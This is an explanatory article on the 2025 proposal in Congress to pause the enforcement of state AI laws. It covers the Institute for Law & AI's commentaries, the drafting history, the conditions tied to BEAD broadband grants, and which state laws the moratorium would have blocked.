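# The Institute for Law & AI's Analyses of the 2025 Moratorium on State AI Laws

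## The proposed moratorium and LawAI's commentaries on it

In May and June 2025, the United States Congress considered a moratorium on state regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). The moratorium, a short provision in the budget package H.R. 1, which Republicans named the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, later cut to five by its sponsors. The House of Representatives passed the bill with the moratorium on May 22, but the Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove it. In the days before the Senate vote, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organization, wrote four short commentaries on the provision's wording. Its lawyers argued that the moratorium would affect more than its sponsors said, including state laws they meant to spare and broadband money the federal government had already awarded, and that it could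 lead to lawsuits by private companies.

### Preemption, reconciliation and BEAD

Under the U.S. Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. The displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption, and it is express when Congress spells it out in the statute. A well-known example is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which forbids states to enforce laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Congress wanted airlines, rather than the federal government, to set fares. The proposed moratorium likewise restricted state regulation without putting federal rules in its place. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group critical of the proposal, objected that it would remove state safeguards "without offering federal alternatives."

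Congress can also influence states by attaching conditions to federal money, which a state can refuse, at least in principle, unlike a preemption statute. The moratorium began as a direct command and became more like a condition on a grant over successive drafts. Much of the legal argument about it concerns the extent of that change.

Senate procedure explains the shift. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster. A budget bill passed through a procedure called reconciliation needs only a simple majority, which Republicans had in 2025, but it must satisfy the Byrd rule. The Center for American Progress (2025) summarizes the rule in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* as barring provisions that do not affect the budget, or whose effect on it is merely incidental to their policy purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan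 official, advises on whether a provision complies. A ban on state AI laws has no obvious budgetary purpose, so its drafters needed to tie it to federal spending.

They chose the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. According to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, Congress created BEAD in 2021 to provide $42.45 billion in grants for bringing internet access to places that lack it. A formula sets each state's share, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, must approve each state's plan for using it.

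Tech Policy Press' *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* reports that NTIA had obligated all of the states' BEAD money (committed it to them, but not necessarily paid it out) by the end of 2024, and that states could not access most of it without further approvals. As of August 2025, none of it had gone to a broadband construction project, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). States had been planning around this money for years, but the Commerce Department still controlled nearly all of it.

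### The case for a pause

The sponsors wanted to prevent a patchwork in which fifty states and many cities each had their own rules for products that companies sell nationally. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led the push for the provision in the House, and Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, led it in the Senate. Obernolte supported some AI legislation. He and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the House version of a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and LawAI supported that bill too.

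The day after the House vote, *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) collected comments from supporters and opponents. One supporter, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that more than 1,000 AI-related measures were pending and that innovators faced the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks." He expected this patchwork to hurt investment, competition and the founding of new companies. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published a similar argument in June. Its *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) also reported more than 1,000 state bills that year and raised concerns about their quality as well as their number.

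That figure counts proposed bills, and legislatures pass only a small share of them. The AEI article itself says some of the worst bills had already failed and most state sessions were over for the year. So the number is better evidence of how much states wanted to regulate AI than of what companies had to comply with in 2025. Supporters of the moratorium could fairly answer that this was the reason to act before the bills became law.

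### The provision and its versions

Every version of the moratorium banned enforcement of laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last category is the broadest and includes computational processes whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision. A paragraph of exceptions, called a rule of construction, exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning roughly those that do not single out AI. It also exempted laws that make AI easier to adopt, such as by streamlining permits or procurement. The Senate versions also tied the ban to BEAD funding.

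The ban applied to enforcing laws, not to passing them. Cantwell (2025) pointed out in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that the difference would hardly matter in practice, since a legislature has little reason to pass a law that nobody can enforce. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, was the senior minority member of Cruz's committee and the provision's main opponent there.

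The House text came out of the Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-May as part of section 43201 of the bill. It would have bound every state, city and county directly for ten years. The same section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to replace its own outdated computer systems and deploy AI, according to Government Executive's *Reconciliation text includes $500 million for modernization and AI at Commerce* (2025). States would have received none of that money, so they could not have avoided the moratorium by declining it.

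Cruz's committee released its own text on June 5. It moved the moratorium into the BEAD statute and offered $500 million for AI infrastructure, on condition that recipients pause their AI rules. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) described the House's ban as replaced by a funding condition. But the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought the text still contained the ban, in much the same form as the House's, and that the ban was therefore unlikely to survive the Byrd rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) quickly noted that the text also let the Commerce Department claw back BEAD grants from states that regulated AI.

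On June 23, Axios (2025) reported that a text approved by the parliamentarian now called the moratorium a "temporary pause." The committee published this version on June 25. It limited the ban to states "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" after the bill became law. Cruz presented this as a voluntary bargain over the $500 million. Cantwell answered that "this section" meant the whole BEAD statute, and therefore all $42.45 billion, a dispute that Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) called a "$40 billion disagreement." Roll Call had reported the $500 million on June 5, although some accounts, including the Center for American Progress's, describe it as an addition of June 25.

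On June 26, the law firm Mintz (2025) told its clients that the parliamentarian had approved the text. The same day, Bloomberg reported that she had told Cruz it might break the rules after all and should be rewritten. A new draft on June 27 limited the clawback to states that took a share of the new $500 million.

The last version appeared on June 29, after Cruz negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had publicly opposed the moratorium. It shortened the pause from ten years to five and named several kinds of law it was meant to exempt. According to the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, these included laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights of publicity, which protect a person's name, image and voice. The new version also required that an exempted law not place an "undue or disproportionate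 burden" on AI.

| Version (2025) | Length | Whom it bound | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | 10 years | Every state and its local governments | Generally applicable laws; laws that ease AI adoption |
| Senate Commerce, June 5 | 10 years | Disputed: every state, or only those that wanted the BEAD money | As in the House text, in outline |
| "Temporary pause," June 25 | 10 years | States with BEAD money obligated after enactment; how much money was at stake was in dispute | No major change |
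| Redraft, June 27 | 10 years | As on June 25, but with the clawback only for states that took new money | No major change |
| Blackburn–Cruz, June 29 | 5 years | As on June 27 | Adds named categories, such as child safety and rights of publicity, and the burden test |

Each revision that moved the moratorium toward a voluntary grant condition made it easier to defend under the Byrd rule but less able to produce uniform rules, which was its purpose. LawAI's *The AI Moratorium—More Deobligation Issues* (2025) observed that after the June 27 redraft, a state could avoid the pause by declining its share of the new money. Rich states that wanted to regulate AI, such as California and New York, could afford to do that, but poorer and more rural states might not. The states would then have been split between two regimes, and those still regulating would have included California, where many of the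 leading AI companies are based.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, nonetheless promised on social media that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws." The Center for American Progress took this as a warning. It reasoned that a pause could reach all fifty states only if the Commerce Department, which ran the BEAD program, made every state's existing BEAD money conditional on the pause. Lutnick's post is weak evidence of how the department would read the statute, but his promise and Cruz's description of an optional program could not both be accurate.

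### LawAI and its four commentaries

LawAI does legal research, advises governments, universities and companies, and runs fellowships for people who want to enter the field. Christoph Winter, an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge, founded and directs it. The executive summary of its 2025 annual report (LawAI 2026) reports a staff of 28, up from 20 a year earlier, and lists no funders. Mackenzie Arnold, who leads LawAI's American policy work, and Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow on the American policy staff, wrote the moratorium commentaries.

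In July 2025, after the Senate vote, LawAI criticized the moratorium as "overbroad and premature preemption of virtually all state AI regulations." It also published a reply to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas who had defended a federal moratorium as a way to keep fragmented state liability rules from hurting smaller developers. The four commentaries are narrower. They focus on how a court would probably interpret particular clauses and hardly discuss whether states should regulate AI. A supporter of the moratorium could have accepted every point in them and asked Cruz to fix the drafting, and one of the commentaries proposes fixes.

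All four deal with the Senate text in its final week, and none with the House version.

In *The AI Moratorium—Deobligation Issues, BEAD Funding, and Independent Enforcement*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) analyzed the "temporary pause" text that the parliamentarian had cleared. They concluded that it put existing BEAD money at risk and that private parties could "probably" enforce it in court. LawAI dates the piece only to June 2025, but a memo the two lawyers drafted on June 26 already refers to it as published.

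*More Deobligation Issues*, the sequel, examines the June 27 redraft and finds that the problem with existing BEAD money is smaller but remains. It must have come out between that redraft and the evening of June 29, because the next commentary, from that evening, mentions two earlier ones.

Arnold and Bullock (2025) addressed the Blackburn–Cruz amendment next, in *The AI Moratorium—the Blackburn Amendment and New Requirements for "Generally Applicable" Laws*. They argued that the burden test would probably undo the protections Blackburn had bargained for. They posted the commentary at 9:55 p.m. on June 29 and revised it 33 minutes later. The Senate voted less than two days after that, and the analysis reflects the short timeline, with a few paragraphs on each clause and little case law.

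LawAI released its June 26 memo last, around June 30, after originally intending to keep it private. The memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), turns the two questions from the first commentary into a procedural objection. It argues that the Byrd rule required the moratorium to be a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending, and that a right for private companies to sue states could not be one. It proposes stating in the moratorium's text that the government could enforce it only by denying or withdrawing the new money.

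The memo is also more cautious than the commentary it builds on. Bullock and Arnold had written publicly that the clawback clause "clearly and unambiguously" covered all $42.45 billion. In the memo, they called that the most likely outcome but "not 100% certain."

Bullock returned to the subject at the end of the year, when Republicans in Congress tried again to preempt state AI laws. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) discusses how Congress and the states should divide authority over AI. *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (Bullock, 2025) revisits the exception that supporters of the moratorium had relied on most, and reports that experts agree very little on what its key phrase means.

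## Which state laws the text would have blocked

A court deciding whether the moratorium blocked a state law would have had to determine whether the law concerned a covered technology, whether it "regulated" that technology, and whether an exception applied. Supporters and critics mostly agreed that the moratorium covered a very broad range of technologies. They disagreed about what counted as regulation and when the exceptions applied, and therefore about whether the moratorium would have blocked ordinary consumer protection, privacy and civil rights laws.

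### What counted as an automated decision system

The text covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. Only the first two had to use AI, which a 2020 federal statute defines roughly as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by humans.

Its definition was the same in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's May draft, *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), as in the last Senate text. It begins with "any computational process," which could be a few lines of code or a spreadsheet formula. The process must be "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence." Because the list uses "or," statistical modeling alone satisfies this condition. The process must also issue a "simplified output," such as a score, classification or recommendation, that serves to "materially influence or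 replace human decision making."

Suppose a car insurer uses its past claims to calculate how much a driver's age, mileage and accident record each add to the risk. It turns the result into a formula that scores every applicant from 1 to 100, and an employee uses the score to set the premium. Even if the formula is thirty years old and never learns or changes, it is a computational process, it comes from a statistical model, and its score influences a human decision. A state rule limiting such scores would therefore concern a covered technology.

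The main limit is the word "materially," which the text does not define. A score that employees usually ignore might not qualify. A cutoff that a manager chose by judgment, such as refusing drivers under 21, might also fall outside the definition because it does not come from data.

Senate Democrats used a similar insurance example. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell warned that the definition could block state oversight of insurance algorithms, autonomous vehicle systems and the models behind utility rates. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, had made a similar argument in May, in the same collection of comments as Thierer. He wrote that the definition covered data-driven technology used in any decision, even about scheduling meetings or shipping goods. He expected the moratorium to stop school boards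 from banning chatbot-written papers, and states from requiring human review before a hospital followed an AI's treatment recommendation.

LawAI wrote little about the definition. In their first commentary, Arnold and Bullock put "automated decision systems" in quotation marks but did not examine the definition's elements, and their Byrd rule memo shortened the list of covered technologies to "artificial intelligence models, [etc.]." They came closest to discussing the definition on June 29, when they warned that facial recognition and data protection laws might lose their exemption, but their argument was about the exception rather than what the definition covered.

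Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, was a prominent supporter of the moratorium who also thought its definitions were broad. He wrote that the definition of AI arguably included advanced spreadsheets and databases. He had objected to similar definitions in state laws and in President Biden's executive order on AI, where they left businesses unsure whether their tools counted as AI. He found the breadth less worrying in the moratorium because, he argued, nobody would need to settle what AI was, only whether a state law singled it out.

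### "Limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating"

Chilson's question does not appear in the ban itself. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's draft applied to laws "regulating" the covered technologies, and the House expanded this to "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" before passing the bill. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that a law can regulate something without targeting it. A speed limit regulates cars, trucks and bicycles but singles out none of them. By the same reasoning, privacy law, consumer protection law and tort law (which makes people pay for harm they cause) regulate AI.

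In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a list of questions and answers last updated on June 3, Frazier and Thierer (2025) were more cautious than Chilson about this wording. They pointed out that the text did not define "regulating" and that dictionaries and judges define it differently. They thought the term covered at least laws that set standards for AI's design, performance, data or documentation, or that imposed liability, taxes or fees specifically on AI. They left open whether it also covered general laws that affected AI incidentally.

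They suggested that courts might resolve the doubt in the states' favor by applying the presumption against preemption. Under this rule, a federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless Congress clearly intended it to. But Frazier and Thierer acknowledged a debate over whether the presumption applies to express preemption, which is how they classified the moratorium.

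The rest of the text also makes the narrow reading harder to defend. If "regulating" meant only singling out AI, the drafters would hardly have needed an exception for generally applicable laws. They might have added one as a precaution, but Venzke took it as a sign that they saw how broad the ban was. Supporters often noted that existing laws already apply to AI, and Frazier and Thierer quoted the Massachusetts attorney general saying so. If those laws survived, AI companies would still have had rules to follow. But the fact that the laws apply to AI also makes it more natural to describe them as regulating AI, so their survival depended heavily on the exception.

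### The exception for generally applicable laws

The House text, which the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints, set three conditions for an exempt law:

1. Its primary purpose and effect were to make AI easier to deploy or adopt.
2. It placed no substantive requirement on the covered technologies, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable systems the same way.
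3. It charged no fee or bond, unless the charge was reasonable and treated AI like comparable systems.

Venzke pointed out that because the word "and" connected the three conditions, a law would, in ordinary English, have to meet all of them to be exempt. A civil rights statute could meet the conditions on requirements and fees, but it would not be exempt because its primary purpose is not to promote AI. The House text separately exempted provisions that carried criminal penalties, but Venzke thought this exemption was unlikely to help civil rights or consumer protection laws.

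Reading "and" as "or" would not have solved the problem, because a law would then have needed to meet only one condition, and even a strict AI law would have been exempt as long as it charged no fee. The sponsors presumably meant that a law had to meet the fee condition and either of the other two, although the House text did not say so. A court might have accepted that reading, since the mention of generally applicable laws would have almost no effect under the literal one.

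Venzke suspected that this was deliberate, because the House had revised the provision but kept the "and." In the committee's draft, the list was longer, and a law apparently had to both remove legal obstacles to AI and streamline permits or similar procedures. The House joined those two items with "or" but did not fix the rest. Somebody had therefore worked on the list, though a hurried drafter could easily have made the same mistake. According to Venzke, one representative insisted at a hearing that the bill spared general laws and told critics to "read the freaking bill." Venzke answered that courts would follow the bill's plain meaning over supporters' remarks.

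Cruz's Senate text of June 5, reprinted in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), dropped the exception for criminal penalties and still joined the three conditions with "and." On June 29, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program* corrected this by requiring a law to meet the fee condition and at least one of the other two. Arnold and Bullock listed the new structure among the less significant changes and did not mention that it answered Venzke's objection. The June 29 version also made the exemption depend on the burden test, so general laws still had no unconditional protection.

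The House's comparison with other systems was also a problem. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports observed that much of what AI does, such as making realistic deepfakes or driving a car, had no earlier equivalent. Courts would have had to decide how to treat laws about these uses, which he thought could take years. Jake Karr of New York University's law school also called the standard confusing, although he agreed in principle that states should rely on general laws. The June 5 text removed the comparison for general laws and gave "a body of common law" (law that judges develop through their decisions) as an example. This avoided Brookman's problem but did not define "generally applicable".

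In his December 2025 commentary on the phrase, Bullock wrote that it would probably exclude a law like California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for frontier AI developers. He did not know how courts would treat a law that never mentions AI but responds to problems AI has created, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act on voice imitation. He was equally unsure about older laws that happen to burden AI more than other technologies. LawAI had looked for court decisions on the phrase and found none that helped much. Bullock expected years of litigation, probably with different courts reaching different answers.

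Bullock was more definite about laws aimed at AI. In *AI Federalism*, published in November, he wrote that the moratorium would have "virtually eliminated targeted state AI regulation and replaced it with nothing." The two views are compatible, since one concerns laws that single out AI and the other concerns the limits of the exception. The House committee's draft already contained an exception, though the November article makes it sound as if the exception was added after the House vote.

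### What supporters expected to survive

Frazier and Thierer listed many laws that states could still enforce, including laws on unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights, and product recalls and defects, as well as common law remedies. Broad privacy laws such as California's would generally remain too, because they apply to businesses based on revenue or the amount of data they handle, whatever technology they use. So would general rules on data security and breach notification. Federal law would continue to apply to AI, and Congress could add to it during the moratorium.

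The institute also explained that the moratorium could block an AI rule added to a general law while leaving the rest of the law in force. For example, it could block an amendment to a state privacy law that required only companies using AI to assess their products' impact. This would limit the damage to general statutes, but states could not easily update them for AI.

Others read the text similarly. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* describes the House provision as apparently not intended to affect neutral laws of general applicability. Cruz maintained that laws not specific to technology, such as those on consumer protection and intellectual property, were safe, according to Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025). When the June 29 version named several kinds of general law, the R Street Institute wrote that it only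 "clarifies what was already true." These statements are good evidence of what the sponsors wanted, but weaker evidence of what the House text would have done, given the problem with "and."

### A survey of sixteen state laws

Haykel (2025) tested these arguments on sixteen enacted state laws, rating how likely the House and June 5 texts were to void each one. The ratings appear in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation.

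| Rating | Laws | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (6) | Colorado's AI Act; two Illinois laws on AI in employment; Utah's AI disclosure law; two California laws, on labeling AI-generated content and on disclosing training data | They place duties specifically on AI or its use |
| Possible (8) | Texas and Connecticut privacy laws; New York and Utah limits on social media features for minors; Maine's limits on government facial recognition; Wisconsin, Virginia and Tennessee laws on synthetic media or a person's likeness | They affect covered technology, but may not target AI or may regulate only its outputs |
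| Unlikely (2) | California and New Hampshire rules on state agencies' own use of AI | They do not appear to involve interstate commerce |

The two laws in the "unlikely" group got that rating because the moratorium covered only technology "entered into interstate commerce." Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* that House lawmakers added that phrase during their negotiations. The phrase did not protect every rule about government use. Haykel thought Maine's law might be at risk because it also restricts agreements with outside companies.

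Haykel chose the laws as case studies for a group that opposed the moratorium, so the ratings do not measure the share of all state law at risk. He acknowledged that preemption could lower compliance costs for startups, and that a court might read "regulating" to cover only laws whose title or main focus was AI. He rejected that reading because it conflicted with the plain meaning of the text.

Haykel's analysis of the Texas privacy law conflicts most clearly with Frazier and Thierer's view. The law gives people rights over their personal data regardless of how a company processes it, which fits Frazier and Thierer's description of a law that would survive. But it also lets people opt out of automated profiling that leads to important decisions about them, and Haykel thought a court could read this as regulating automated decision systems. They could both be right, because a court could have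 blocked only the profiling provision.

### Rules for "all automated decision-making systems"

Frazier and Thierer advised states to write technology-neutral laws. They suggested that a state could strengthen its general discrimination law "for all automated decision-making systems used in lending" instead of passing a law on AI discrimination in loan applications. They said this would cover AI without singling it out.

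But the moratorium also covered automated decision systems. The House text exempted a requirement on them only if the same general law imposed it in the same manner on comparable systems that were neither AI nor automated decision systems. A lending rule limited to automated systems would apply to few systems of that kind. A state could point to simple programs that reject applicants below a fixed income and use no statistical model, since these might fall outside the definition, but they would be weak support for calling the law general.

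Thierer had taken a different position in May, when he wrote that the moratorium would "rightly limit" attempts to regulate AI indirectly through new rules on automated decision-making. A lawmaker who followed the June advice could therefore have written the kind of rule Thierer had criticized. A ban on lending discrimination that applied however the lender made its decision would have been safer.

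Chilson's own advice came closer to this. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* quotes him as saying that states could save some AI disclosure rules by requiring all similar systems, "AI or not," to disclose key characteristics. The article finds the supporters' argument about existing laws arguably right in some cases. Chilson's solution works less well for rules about things only AI does, the difficulty Brookman had raised.

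### Colorado's AI Act and a general consumer law

Colorado's AI Act (SB 24-205), enacted in May 2024, requires developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including through impact assessments and risk management policies. The moratorium would have blocked the act, at least if Colorado was bound by the moratorium, because the act regulates AI systems, many of which companies sell across state lines, and is neither intended to speed up AI adoption nor generally applicable.

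Nobody in this debate seriously disputed that the text would have blocked the Colorado law. Haykel thought this likely, Venzke expected it, and Chilson welcomed it. Chilson mocked a clause in the law under which calculators and spellcheckers do not count as AI unless they become a substantial factor in an important decision. He wrote that blocking the law was "a good thing" if it regulated spell-check as AI.

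If the supporters were right about the exception, Coloradans could still have used general civil rights law against a company whose software discriminated. But companies would not have had to check for discrimination beforehand. When Frazier and Thierer wrote that existing laws already addressed many of AI's harms, they were mostly describing remedies for harm that had already happened.

It is less clear whether the moratorium would have blocked a general consumer protection statute. Suppose a state wants to use its ban on deceptive sales practices against a company whose chatbot gives customers false information about refunds. On Chilson's reading, the statute would not be blocked because it does not single out AI. On Venzke's reading, the statute regulates AI and would be blocked unless it qualified for the exception. It would not qualify under the House and June 5 texts, read literally,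 because its primary purpose is not to promote AI. The June 29 text lists laws on unfair or deceptive practices as an example of general law, but they would still have to pass the burden test.

The statute would probably have survived under any version of the moratorium. The sponsors said they wanted to spare it, and a court would have had good reason to avoid a reading that made the exception nearly useless. The company could still have argued otherwise, and the state would have had to spend time and money responding.

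Utah's AI law combines the two cases. It requires some businesses to tell customers they are dealing with AI, and it makes businesses liable when AI violates consumer protection law. According to Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the law's Republican sponsor, Kirk Cullimore, said that deceptive practices were already illegal and that the bill "just clarifies liability when AI is involved." The moratorium could have removed that clarification while leaving the older law in force.

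### The airline precedent

Both sides compared the moratorium with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. Frazier and Thierer cited it, along with the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, among the cases in which Congress limited state regulation to protect a national market. In those cases, they wrote, Congress displaced state rules without creating a new federal regime and relied on existing law for the remaining problems.

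Bullock agreed that preemption without new federal rules had precedent and wasn't necessarily wrong, but he objected to the moratorium's scope. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 preempted state laws on rates, routes and services but left most other state laws about airplanes alone. States could still decide who paid for damaged luggage, how to zone the land around airports, and whether anyone could drive an airplane down a public highway. He wrote that a ban on enforcing any state law that regulated airplanes would have been "totally out of the question in 1978."

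Bullock added that Congress had decades of experience with air travel when it specifically decided that neither it nor the states should control fares. Supporters of the moratorium, by contrast, mostly said that federal AI rules would come later. Bullock acknowledged that they had a reasonable argument for acting early, because states can regulate a new technology badly and their first rules can be hard to undo. But he said Congress could not yet know which problems were local. He compared the moratorium to a ban on state regulation of electricity soon after its invention, which would have left the federal government licensing electricians.

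The moratorium's exemption for generally applicable laws would not have saved many of the airplane laws Bullock listed, though supporters could cite it to argue that the moratorium was narrower than his comparison suggests. A state licensing requirement for pilots, for example, singles out aviation as clearly as Colorado's law singles out AI.

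## Broadband money and private lawsuits

Under the Senate text, a law like Colorado's was at risk only if the state accepted certain federal money. Cruz called this a free choice, but LawAI argued that a state that accepted the money would risk losing far more than its share of the new $500 million and would probably expose itself to private lawsuits.

### The money clauses

The June 25 text relied on three subsections of the BEAD statute:

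- Subsection (p) restricted NTIA. Once the bill became law, the agency could not obligate BEAD money to a state that was violating the pause.
- Subsection (q) was the pause itself. It barred a state from enforcing its AI laws if NTIA obligated BEAD money to it after the bill became law.
- Subsection (g) already let NTIA take grants back. The bill added a new ground for doing so: failure to comply with (q), or with (r), a rule about contracts for AI infrastructure.

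NTIA had already obligated the original $42.45 billion, so Arnold and Bullock read subsection (p) as a condition only on the new $500 million and any later funding. But subsection (g) covered "grant funds awarded to an eligible entity" (a state or territory), whatever their source or date. If a state took any of the new money and then broke the pause, NTIA could withdraw the state's entire BEAD grant.

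The rest of (g) supports this reading. The other grounds for withdrawal include poor performance and wasteful spending, which plainly concern a state's original grant. The phrase "grant funds" applies to every ground on the list, and it would be odd for it to mean the whole grant when the ground is waste but only the new money when it is a state's AI laws. A state could have replied that courts expect Congress to state grant conditions unambiguously, and that Congress had not clearly warned of so large a penalty.

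NTIA would have had discretion over whether to impose the penalty, but a breach of subsection (r) would also have allowed it to do so. That subsection required a state to certify that its grant recipients used contracts NTIA had negotiated, or got terms at least as cost-effective. In principle, a state could have lost its broadband money over a procurement dispute unrelated to AI regulation.

### Utah's $317 million

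Cantwell illustrated the danger with Utah, which had a BEAD grant of $317 million and a law requiring some businesses to disclose their use of AI. Her example assumes that Utah refuses the new money, while LawAI's main argument concerns a state that accepts it.

The bill reserved $25 million of the $500 million for negotiating contracts. If NTIA had divided the other $475 million in proportion to existing BEAD grants, Utah would have received about $3.5 million. If Utah had taken this money and kept enforcing its disclosure law because its lawyers thought the law was exempt, NTIA could have disagreed and withdrawn both the $3.5 million and Utah's existing $317 million grant. Utah would therefore have risked about $90 of existing funding for each dollar of new funding. Arnold and Bullock pointed out that even an unintentional violation could lead to this loss, and that the vague exceptions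 made such a violation easy to commit.

LawAI thought it only "possible" that the text would affect states that refused the new money. NTIA would first have needed another reason to withdraw Utah's original grant, such as poor performance. If NTIA then gave the money back to Utah, that would have been a new obligation made after the bill became law, so Utah would have had to accept the pause to get it. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation considered this the most important part of the new text, according to Axios. He said it let the administration rescind grants and restart them only for states that agreed to the pause.

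Cantwell thought Utah's money would be frozen even if NTIA withdrew nothing. She relied on wording in (p) that also barred NTIA from obligating money for the expenditures of "any other subgrantee," such as an internet provider hired to lay cable. Utah had not yet committed its $317 million to any such company, and she concluded that it could not do so until it certified compliance with the pause. The text also required every state to certify compliance in its regular BEAD reports, whether or not it took new money.

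| Utah's choice under the June 25 text | Cruz | LawAI | Cantwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes new money, then breaks the pause | Could lose BEAD funding | Could lose all $317 million | Could lose all $317 million |
| Refuses new money | Unaffected | Unaffected, unless NTIA withdraws the old grant for another reason | Cannot use the $317 million until it certifies compliance |

### Cruz's reply and the redraft

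The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a one-page summary from Cruz's side, said the pause would bind a state "if - and only if" it chose to receive part of the $500 million. This answered Cantwell but did not address LawAI's main argument, which was about states that made that choice. Cruz's office also told Broadband Breakfast that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed that "this applies only to the unobligated $500M." But the budget office estimates what bills cost, and its view would not have bound NTIA or a court.

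By June 30, Cruz's disagreement with LawAI had narrowed. Neenan (2025) reported in *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* that, according to Cruz's office, states could lose BEAD funding only if they took the extra money. That is close to LawAI's main claim, though Cruz still stressed that states could decline the money, while LawAI stressed what they would risk by accepting it.

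Some supporters thought the risk to existing grants was useful. Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz's Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* quotes an unnamed AI company saying that states would be more careful about costly AI mandates "when they stand to lose federal grants for doing so." It also reports that AI companies disagreed about whether to put BEAD money at risk.

Stephanie Weiner, a former chief counsel of NTIA, wrote in Tech Policy Press that if the sponsors wanted to condition only the new money, they could have referred to the subsection that provided it. The June 27 redraft did this, and the June 29 version from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn kept the change. In the June 29 version, subsection (p) covers only the new $500 million, and the pause, the certification and the new ground for withdrawal apply only to states that received some of it.

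This removed most of the textual basis for Cantwell's claim about frozen money and for LawAI's weaker claim. The Center for American Progress, which had shared many of Cantwell's concerns, acknowledged that the redraft addressed nearly all of them. But (g) still let NTIA withdraw "grant funds" of any kind from a participating state that broke the pause. Utah could now safely refuse the new money, at least on paper, but accepting it would still have put the $317 million at risk.

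Cantwell then turned from the amendment's text to the Commerce Department's power over the program. In *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, a statement from her side of the Senate Commerce Committee, she warned that Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless it included the new money. Cruz's office answered that she was "still wrong." The amendment did not expressly give Lutnick this power, but states depended on his department. NTIA had changed BEAD's rules on June 9 and asked for new final plans by September 4. Weiner noted that the agency could add conditions when it approved plans and that states would find its BEAD decisions unusually hard to challenge in court.

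Later events made Cantwell's worry about the department more plausible. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the department to restrict BEAD funding for states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025). He did this without the statute Cruz had proposed.

A state could also have challenged such pressure under the Constitution. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten states' existing Medicaid funding to make them join an expansion of the program. On Cantwell's reading, the June 25 text would have made a similar threat, because states that refused a new condition would have lost access to existing funding. A state that accepted the new money would have had a weaker case, since it had agreed to the terms. BEAD grants were also much smaller than Medicaid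 funding, so a court might have found the threat less coercive.

### Whether companies could go to court

Some commentators argued that only the Commerce Department could enforce the pause, and that the secretary could choose how strictly to do so. If so, a state that valued its AI law more than the grant could have kept the law and accepted the penalty. Private lawsuits would have removed that option, because a court could have blocked the law even if the department took no action.

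Arnold and Bullock thought private parties could "probably" enforce the pause. They started from the wording of (q), under which no covered state "may enforce" a law regulating AI. This flat prohibition doesn't mention the department or its discretion, and it closely follows the May draft from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025). Cruz's committee changed which states the ban covered but kept it as a ban, though it could have rewritten it as a promise in a grant agreement.

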